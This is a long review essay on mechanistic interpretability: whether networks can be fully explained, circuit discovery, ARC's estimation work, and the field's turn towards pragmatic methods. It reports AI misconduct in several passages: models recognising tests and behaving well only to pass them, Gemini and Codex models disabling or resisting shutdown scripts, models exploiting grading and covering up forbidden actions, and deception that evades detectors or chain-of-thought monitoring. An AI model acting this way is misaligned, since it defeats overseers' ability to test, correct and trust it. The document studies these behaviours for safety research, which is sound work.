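Researchers may not need to choose between some competing explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Reading a neuron as "both on" or "not both on" gives equivalent interpretations. "h₁ counts the inputs" and "h₁ shows whether any input is on" are both true of the small network, but they are not equivalent, because a network could detect that some input is on without counting.

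Sun and Toneva also devised a test for whether two networks share an interpretation, which works without knowing what that interpretation is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task. Then they check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if there is no difference and 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more.

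They tried this on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01. On the task of choosing the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

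The method still has to restrict which translations are allowed. Otherwise, one network would implement every algorithm for its task, and there would be no difference between equivalent and rival interpretations. For the language models, the method also relied on circuits that other researchers had found, so a mistake in those circuits could affect the score.

In larger models, circuits that look different can do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, in prompts with either common or rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, even when the search was repeated with the same kind of prompt. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and swapping activations between the two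 kinds of prompt did no harm. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained by Makou and colleagues to use two separate rules, so weak tests alone do not explain the negative result. They did not look for differences between individual features.

Other work has found that the differences between explanations matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found through different but defensible analysis choices, and they were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. Setting neurons to zero and patching in activations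 from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether two circuits are competing explanations by comparing their diagrams. They have to test each circuit on the other's inputs and check that the result does not depend on how they disable the rest of the network.

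## Can a large model be completely explained?

Nobody has explained a large language model as thoroughly as researchers have explained networks trained on modular addition, and ARC does not fully understand even a network with 432 parameters. The work may just be unfinished, but some critics think a complete explanation is impossible because a faithful one would be too long for anyone to read, too hard to find, or full of concepts that people lack. How serious these objections are depends on who or what will use the explanation.

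### Short explanations and rare cases

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a complete explanation of a large model may be too long for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Explaining the model that briefly would mean compressing it by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller.

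A compressed account can keep a model's main features, but it loses the rare cases that no simple rule handles correctly. Much of the model's complexity exists to deal with these cases, and the risks often arise there. An account that correctly predicted 99.99% of a model's answers would be wrong about 100,000 answers in every billion.

The claim about size is too strong, because a network can be much larger than a good explanation of it, as the work on modular addition shows. The worry about rare cases has better support. For example, the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small matched nearly all of the model's right answers but few of its mistakes.

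A long explanation can include rare cases. If it covers ten million features, one of them can be a feature that is active once in a billion tokens. The argument from length therefore shows only that no one could understand all of a complete explanation, not that such an explanation is impossible.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also have an argument that applies to explanations of any length. They regard large networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather without following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that a model reasons in steps a person could grasp.

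The comparison with the weather has a weakness. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because nobody has arranged them, but training does arrange a network's weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* similarly contrasts a model's parameters, which training has heavily optimised to look good to people and possibly to fool them, with nature, which nothing has optimised in this way. If a network misbehaves only when its input contains a password, a description of its average behaviour could be excellent and still leave out the password.

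### Who could hold all the detail?

Leo Gao, first author of the work on networks with few connections, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao accepts that the goal has no fully rigorous definition and may be unattainable, but argues that researchers can measure progress towards it. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they use weaker tests and can tighten them as the methods improve. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, an early language model. Researchers could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

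A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail that a model takes in from the world. The commenter added that it wouldn't help to let the person answer one specific question at a time, with unlimited time to look things up, because a perfect answer has to rule out any hidden structure in the model that would make the answer wrong.

How much an explanation must cover depends on the question. "Why did the model call this apple a phone?" is about one run, and the computational trace records everything that took part in it. If the model also contains a password detector that stayed inactive during that run, the detector had no effect on the answer. "Does the model ever deliberately put flaws into code?" is about every input, so overlooking a single password that triggers this behavior can make the answer wrong. Many people want complete explanations in order to settle questions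 of this second kind, so the possibility of missing something is a serious objection.

Railton's division of labour offers a partial solution. A team could share the checking, with each member showing that one part of the model does not affect the answer. But this works only if the parts are independent as well as simple, because parts that interact can produce behaviour that none of them produces alone. As ARC points out, someone who examined a model one neuron at a time would never find deception, because deception depends on how components interact.

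Real components often fail this condition. The commenter says even approximate arguments are hard in practice because of self-repair and attention heads that make the right answer less likely. Another commenter asks whether explanations might exist for every small region of inputs but not for all inputs together. Even ARC's explanation of its 10-parameter network had to work region by region.

### How hard is the search?

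Even a manageable explanation is useful only if someone can find it. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies this theory to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks built like the small two-input network but usually much larger.

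One problem in explaining a network is finding a small *sufficient circuit*, a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, so researchers need a method that doesn't test every set.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-hard*, even for a single input. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a manageable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Using shallow networks does not remove the difficulty. Nor does settling for a circuit close to the smallest possible size, in any of the five senses of approximation that they studied. Other searches are easier:

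| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's output on one input | NP-hard |
| A small circuit that gives the network's output on every input | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one given set of inputs but not to another | Easy |
| Whether the output on one input survives the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group | Manageable if the group is small |
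| A circuit of any size that works on one input, with one neuron it cannot do without | Easy |

The second problem is harder because, for each candidate circuit, the researcher also has to search for an input on which the circuit and the network differ. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits seem faithful on test inputs but fail on others.

Removing neurons one at a time solves the last problem in the table. The whole network gives the right output, so if the network with every neuron removed does not, some removal must be the first to change the output. The researcher puts that neuron back and stops. For 100 neurons, this procedure takes at most 100 trials, but the remaining circuit may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need. Popular automatic methods also delete components one at a time when doing so makes little difference, so Adolfi and colleagues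 expect them to find circuits of this kind rather than minimal ones.

These results are about the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard and still be easy for the networks that training produces. Researchers can also translate the single-input problems into a standard logic problem that existing programs solve reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes another approach, aiming for automatic methods that come with proofs.

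The theorems also bear more on short explanations than on complete ones. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the hard part is finding a small one. A complete explanation, which omits no relevant cause, can be as long as necessary, but it must be right about every input, and the easy searches do not guarantee that.

A deliberately scrambled network could be even harder to explain. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. ARC accepts that ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless if someone scrambled a network's weights this way. It proposes to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

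Training history affects a network's behavior only through the weights, but researchers might still need that history to find out what the weights do.

### Concepts that people lack

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject the goal of exhaustively mapping a model's circuits and features. They argue that the method does not scale well to larger models, and that even a complete map would not be enough to understand a model. Neuroscientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but this has not been enough to understand how it works.

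But the worm's wiring diagram shows only which cells connect, while the map that Hewitt and colleagues reject would also show what each part does. The diagram is more like a list of a network's weights, which supporters of the ideal agree is not an explanation. The objection about scale is stronger.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept, so they propose new words for machine concepts and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. To try this out, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and learned a representation for each one without changing the model's weights. One word let them control the length of answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's idea of a good answer, and prompts that used it helped show what kinds of answers the model rated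 highly. Such words make a concept easier to discuss and control, but they do not identify the circuits that produce it.

The harder question is whether people could learn all the concepts that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that a model relies on but nobody could translate into terms people understand. According to the strong version of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in some suitable class. According to the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

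The idea comes from an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Similarly, perhaps any mind of a certain kind can understand any other of that kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this principle as a conjecture, without defining the class of minds or arguing that the principle is true. They say that interpretability research will fail if even the weak version is false.

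The analogy is not enough to support the principle. Given enough time, a person with a pencil can carry out the arithmetic of any network. At one step per second, a trillion steps would take about 32,000 years and would produce a record of the computation rather than an explanation. The principle requires a shorter account that people could learn. If "most" means most of the variance in a model's behaviour, the weak version of the principle could be true even if people could never understand the rare cases.

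Chess provides some evidence that people can learn new concepts from a model. Hewitt and colleagues describe earlier work that extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters, who hadn't known them before. However, the researchers deliberately looked for teachable concepts, so the experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts can't be taught. Hewitt and colleagues do not expect people to be able to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause drastic mistakes.

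### An explanation for an algorithm

ARC avoids the problem of alien concepts because its explanations would only have to be usable by an algorithm, not understandable to humans.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC that year, described what a complete explanation of a chess program would do. An algorithm given the explanation could estimate how often the program would win from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. The explanation would not teach a person the rules of chess. If the program played badly on purpose in some positions, the algorithm would estimate a lower chance of winning from those positions, but it would not report that the program wasn't trying.

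Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. When a search algorithm or a simulation of billiard balls gives a surprising result, people have nearly always understood it in the end. Christiano thinks this bet is very likely right. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

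The history of mathematics and physics is weaker evidence for the first bet than it seems. People found the regularities in these fields by hand, so they may mostly have noticed ones that were simple enough to explain, while training can also find regularities that aren't.

The Alignment Research Center's earlier argument for the second bet, in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, started from the hope that an explanation would have no more parameters than the model. An automatic search could then build the explanation alongside the model, changing the explanation about as much as the model changes at each training step.

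ARC's own counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but some correlations between cells may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can therefore be longer than the system it explains. ARC replies that such a pattern matters only if it appears often enough when the system runs, in which case a search that used as much computing as running the system could find it.

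### Facts with no further explanation

Some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A model gives Canberra as the capital of Australia because that fact was in its training data, and no study of the weights would reveal why Australia chose Canberra. An explanation has to take such facts for granted. But if it may take any fact for granted, it could assume that "the model behaves well when people ask it to", which is what people wanted it to explain.

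An explanation also should not include everything that could in principle be explained. Suppose a model has learned the times of high tide and the phases of the Moon as separate facts, without learning that gravity connects them. A program that searched for the best explanation might work out the theory of tides, which plays no part in how the model works, and run out of computing time before reaching the parts of the model that matter for safety.

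In 2026, ARC proposed treating the network and its data differently. A network is a computation, so all the structure it has learned should have an explanation. The data come from the world, so researchers may have to learn about them from examples; ARC notes that nobody could deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. Learning this from samples is safe because the world, unlike the model's parameters, was not shaped by training that could lead to deception.

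This makes it harder to assume good behaviour. "This model always behaves well" is a statement about the model and needs an explanation based on its weights, unlike a short fact about the world such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

Christiano also distinguishes what a model has learned from the accidental details of its behaviour, which are far too numerous to list. The explanation should cover what the model has learned, and the algorithm that uses the explanation can work out more of the accidental details if it has more computing time. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 on-off inputs that outputs 1 in 49% of cases, where a rough calculation predicts 50%. There may be no reason for the difference. If only the first ten inputs affect the output, the explanation just has to include that fact, because the algorithm can then check all 1,024 combinations of those inputs and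 get the exact average.

Samples of the data can be used to estimate properties of the inputs, without running the network on each sample. Suppose we want to estimate the average output of a network that squares its input, where the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 1. Averaging the network's outputs on N examples gives an expected squared error of 6/N. Using the same examples to estimate the mean of the inputs, then calculating the average output from that estimate, reduces the error to about 4/N. ARC expects similar gains in more complicated cases, but says it has spent very little time on realistic data.

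ARC's distinction specifies which facts researchers may assume, but not yet how to discover them. It is also harder to apply to models that use search engines or talk to people, because the results then depend on things outside the network.

### Predicting a network without running it

In May 2026, ARC reported its clearest success so far. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of untrained networks from their weights alone.

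The average output of one neuron is easy to calculate. Suppose the neuron computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing its negative values with zero gives an average of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03.

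In later layers, the activations depend on one another and no longer follow exact bell curves. Wu and colleagues therefore pass a summary from layer to layer that contains the average of each activation and, for more accuracy, how pairs of activations vary together. They can add corrections for groups of three or more, but these are small in a wide random network because each neuron's input is the sum of so many small contributions.

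To reach a typical error of ε in a network with n neurons per layer, the two methods take time proportional to

sampling: n² / ε²

estimating from the weights: n / ε²

The second method is therefore faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth as their width grows, provided the permitted error is small enough. It also assumes that each layer applies a polynomial instead of replacing negative totals with zero.

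The experiments used the ordinary rule. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not tried to make the code fast.

The advantage was even greater for rare events. Sampling N inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than 1 in N. With a similar amount of computing, the new method could sometimes estimate the probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in N with an error below 30%, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. This partly answers the objection about rare cases, because the method can estimate an event's probability without observing the event.

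But a random network has learned nothing, so it has no features or circuits, and treating its weights as random is accurate because they are random. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, which shows that a claim is true in the simplest case and then that it stays true at each further step. Here, each further step would be a step of training, and ARC expects this part of the proof to be much harder.

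Training can make a few particular interactions very important. For example, a network that detects a three-word password depends on one specific combination of three words. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four, and the method cannot identify in advance which of them training has made important. ARC hopes to supply the algorithm with information about which groups to examine, updated at every training step. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical sample from a more structured kind of randomness, though ARC does not think this works in its present form.

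In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC says that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding such structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag". Christiano likewise says that ARC cannot yet provide the exhaustive explanations it wants "even for the simplest networks". ARC's explanation of the 10-parameter network is an exception, but the method used does not scale.

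### Can AI do the reverse engineering?

Automation could make long explanations more practical. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a project on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. At that rate, people could not explain a whole model by hand.

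Christiano says that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical research and that its researchers already use them extensively. In 2026, ARC was recruiting someone to automate as much of its work as possible. This is evidence that AI can help people look for methods of explanation, but not that it has completely explained a large model.

Christiano also worries that AI systems may continue to produce "slop" when they do conceptual research, and that people may not understand the systems' solutions quickly enough to trust them. An AI system could write a million convincing descriptions of features, but somebody would still have to check that they were right and that nothing was missing.

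ARC wants to measure the quality of explanations by computer instead of relying on human judgement. ARC argues that finding explanations would then become an ordinary search problem, which the methods used to train networks might solve. An AI system could not get an explanation approved just by making it sound convincing, and nobody would need to read the explanation. But as long as "mechanistic" has no formal definition, a person still has to judge whether a method qualifies.

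## How far should the ideal guide practical interpretability work?

Companies are releasing large models that nobody can yet explain completely, so researchers have to decide which claims an incomplete explanation can support. An incomplete explanation can be enough to show that a model contains a mechanism for recognising tests, since researchers only have to find one. But they would have to account for the whole network to show that it contains no mechanism for deceiving its users, because such a mechanism could be in any part that nobody has explained.

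Most practical uses fall somewhere between these two cases:

| Use | What researchers need to know | What can go wrong if they know no more |
|---|---|---|
| Steering one behaviour | A change to the activations that alters it | Other behaviour changes too |
| Fixing a bug | One cause of the failure | The same failure has other causes |
| Investigating an incident | What caused one particular run | The finding does not apply to other runs |
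| Monitoring a model in use | A signal that accompanies the misconduct | Misconduct without the signal goes unnoticed |
| Predicting how a later model will behave | The mechanism, and why training produced it | The later model works differently |
| Ruling out a kind of mechanism | Every part of the network that could contain one | A single omission makes the conclusion false |

Ordinary testing can make up for many gaps in the knowledge needed for steering. For example, it will show if a change to the activations ruins a model's arithmetic. Testing helps much less with ruling out a mechanism, because the mechanism may stay inactive in every test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes one of the field's older hopes, that researchers would fully reverse-engineer a model and so rule out deception with certainty.

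### Steering a model that recognised its tests

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up the aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and moved to work that it can check against practical tasks. The paper's lead example is an experiment by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic.

When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Lindsey's team took the model's activations for a prompt along the lines of "you are in a test", and subtracted its activations for one along the lines of "you are talking to a real user". The difference, v, is a *steering vector*. During the tests, the team then changed the model's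 activations to

new activations = original activations − c × v

where c sets the strength of the change. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the model misbehaved at a rate of about 8%.

The team did not need to know which circuits detect a test or how training produced them. One pair of prompts was enough. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although Google DeepMind says it would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier.

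The missing knowledge limits what we can conclude from the 8%. The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause some of the misbehaviour it seems to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened here but considers it important to check. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the absence of such mentions did not reliably show that the steering had worked as intended. The experiment is a good reason to distrust the 0%, but it does not measure how often the model would misbehave in real use.

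### Why Google DeepMind changed course

The team reasoned partly that models now do things researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they are being tested and exploiting flaws in how they are graded. Progress on full reverse engineering had also disappointed the team. Large dictionaries still leave substantial errors, self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret, and models designed to be interpretable, such as weight-sparse transformers, show no sign of becoming efficient enough to replace the most capable models. Modern models also use tools and act over many steps, which makes their behaviour harder to trace.

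The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It especially values results in the next two to five years, in case artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, arrives that soon.

The team also suspects that a complete explanation would have to cover both some clear structure, which determines the main features of a network's behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or to limit how much it can matter. That seems reasonable for steering, but risky for ruling out a mechanism, since a rare and dangerous one could well be in the tail.

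The team measures progress by *proxy tasks* rather than by completeness. Researchers can attempt these tasks on today's models as stand-ins for a goal they cannot yet test. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, one group can train a model to have a hidden aim, and another group, who don't know what it is, can try to discover it. Success at a good proxy task would make researchers more confident about the real goal.

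The team adopted this approach after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For months it reduced their reconstruction error without learning whether they were useful, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for any given purpose. It learned more by trying to use them. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good, however, at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. Nanda concludes that they help researchers who don't know what is happening inside a model, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

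Sometimes the simplest method is to read what a model writes and change its prompt, without examining its internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was warned while working through maths problems that asking for the next one would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. This explanation was good enough for Gemini, which always complied once the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority. It did not carry over to every model, however. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

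### A repair without an explanation

Even within one model, a repair can depend on details that nobody understands. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that operates live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, it would try to type into a search box on a page without one.

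A simple classifier, trained on the activations at the end of the prompt before the model had written anything, ranked pairs of one invalid and one valid action correctly about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Steering along the classifier's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invalid actions would fall from about 33% to about 10%.

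But the steering lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt presented the actions. Attempts to find the mechanism were less successful. The best adjustment to particular attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9% of the invalid actions. Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the choice, but not which property of the list caused the invalid actions. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list.

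A developer who controls the prompt format could still use this repair, but someone who expects the format to change would need to know what the direction represents and why it depends on the format.

### The case for full understanding

The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarises Nanda's view: the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Leo Gao disagrees. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Gao argues that repairs nobody understands are likely to fail without warning, and compares them to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until it works. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to know whether it will work on the next model, which may be very different from current ones.

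Gao also compares two ways of finding a bug. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and guess what happens between them, or use a debugger, which shows the program's internal state directly. With a debugger, programmers often discover that they had been making several false assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when different hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as when a scheming model behaves just like one that isn't scheming.

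Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, but Gao thinks that weaker versions provide enough feedback to guide research. In one, researchers predict a feature's activations from its written explanation alone, put the predictions into the model in place of the real activations, and see whether the model gets worse. Another applies causal scrubbing to circuits. Gao admits that stricter tests create an incentive problem, because a researcher who adopts one will get results that look less impressive than earlier work. To address this, Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

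A commenter on Gao's essay considers a developer who has a detector for deceptive thoughts and penalises the model during training whenever the detector responds. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving anyone, or by representing deception in a way the detector misses. The more the developer relies on the detector, the more training favours the second solution. The commenter thinks full understanding might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause rather than train against a symptom. But the same problem would arise if developers trained a model to look good under a supposedly complete explanation that had gaps.

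Newer evidence also suggests that full understanding may be closer than Google DeepMind's team thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in an early image model. Training similar models with ordinary architectural improvements made 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron responses (counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable.

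If this holds up, researchers could study neurons directly and avoid many of the problems with dictionaries. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. Labels also leave out how the neurons interact. In a network with a million neurons, the unexplained 2% would be 20,000 neurons.

### Can a proxy task measure understanding?

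yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that Google DeepMind's approach keeps two scores, one for understanding a model and one for improving a measured result, and that in practice only the second counts. Methods that examine a model's internals take extra work, but they have to compete with methods that avoid this work. The research that survives is then whatever won the competition, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works.

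The blogger yogesh uses the example of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given sentence, and that the translation may describe things the activations do not contain. yogesh concludes that the method fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety tool, since the translations could describe thoughts the monitored model did not have. The first criticism is fair. The seriousness of the second depends on how often the translations are wrong, which researchers could measure on models with known hidden aims.

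Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding. Such tasks include finding a model's hidden aim and predicting the result of a new experiment. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should stop the refusals, and it does. Gao and colleagues' prediction that their sparse model would fail on long nested lists would also qualify. But passing one such test shows only that the explanation is right about that prediction. The hidden-aim task also had a flaw, because the researchers could search the model's training data, which contained the suspicious documents that had given it the aim.

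A proxy task can also stop tracking the real goal. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a poorly chosen test and miss every strategic lie. The team recommends regularly looking for such failures and trying the method on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the new approach, objects that this advice does not tell researchers how to notice when the task has stopped tracking the goal. Researchers cannot compare the two directly, because the goal concerns models that do not exist yet. An explanation of how the detector works would help, because it could show that the detector was responding to the explicit thought rather than to the lie.

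### Quick wins and long bets

Critics also worry that researchers who want results soon will miss the most important discoveries. One reader argues in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's theories, least of all before the theories existed. Someone who considered only plans likely to work within ten years might never have started work on either theory.

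Google DeepMind concedes that this might be right, and says that its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It wants some researchers to continue with it, but thinks curiosity already attracts more people to basic science than the results justify, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. The team's rule of stopping to check after about two weeks is meant to make people decide consciously whether to continue, and they can still go on with a hard problem using a different approach. Asked whether it is just giving up, the team answers "Maybe?" It has given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making AGI safe, which it thinks doesn't require near-complete reverse engineering.

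Another commenter defends the team, arguing that most progress comes from small improvements and that these could greatly reduce the risks from AI even if none solves the whole problem. Much of the disagreement is about whether small improvements do add up in this way. Partial explanations are worth having as soon as they work if each improvement removes some of the risk, but many partial successes could leave the main danger almost unchanged if that danger is a capable model that hides its aims from every available test.

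### Aims between a quick repair and a full explanation

One intermediate aim is a guarantee that covers every input in a limited set. For example, suppose each input to the small two-input network can be any number from 0 to 1, and let s be the sum of the two inputs. If s is at most 1, the output is s. If s is greater than 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. Either way, the output is between 0 and 1, so two lines of algebra cover infinitely many inputs. The guarantee does not cover larger inputs, and when both inputs are 3, the output is −4.

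For a language model, such a guarantee might be that no prompt in a certain format can activate a certain feature, or that a repair removes a fault without changing any other answer in the set. If the claim is false, a search may find a counterexample. Software engineers similarly prove that one routine never reads the wrong part of memory, without claiming that the whole program is free of bugs. The set has to be defined precisely, which is harder for "harmful requests" than for "prompts with at most ten words from this list". Ordinary attention layers are also hard to analyse with existing proof tools.

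Hu and colleagues want researchers to be clearer about how much they have established. They start from the warning that every result depends on how one measures it, and then propose five principles, which amount to these questions:

1. Is the mechanism really organised in the units under study, such as neurons or features?
2. Does the network use the information that researchers can find in its activations?
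3. What does a component do, beyond making a difference when someone disturbs it?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
5. What stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and does that suggest a different choice of unit?

Their examples from neuroscience show why the third and fourth questions need separate experiments. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the region is permanently damaged, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect does not reveal what the region itself does. In mice preparing to move, researchers briefly silenced a region in one half of the brain, and its activity soon returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced the region in both halves, its activity did not recover before it was time to move. Apparently, each half could maintain the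 plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one half alone could not have shown.

By these standards, the work on website actions has shown that the model represents a coming mistake and that changing one direction affects it, but not what the direction does or how it interacts with the rest of the network. The questions help researchers find such gaps, but not decide when an explanation is good enough to use.

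Orgad and colleagues (2026) would judge findings by whether people can act on them. They note that interpretability has a reputation for little practical effect, such as on how developers change their models, and their checklist for researchers begins with defining a clear goal. The same work can rank very differently by this standard and by Hu and colleagues' principles. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was immediately useful but explained little, while the work on modular addition explains a great deal about a network that nobody needs to fix.

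### Anthropic's new priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change similar to Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues basic research on how models think and how their training generalises, including descriptions at different levels of abstraction.

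One reason is that Anthropic has more incidents to investigate. Its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or which part of the situation influenced it. These questions are about particular runs, so investigators can answer them with a partial explanation.

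Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may no longer be enough. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, the method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown will become less dependable, and practical work will have to rely more on activations.

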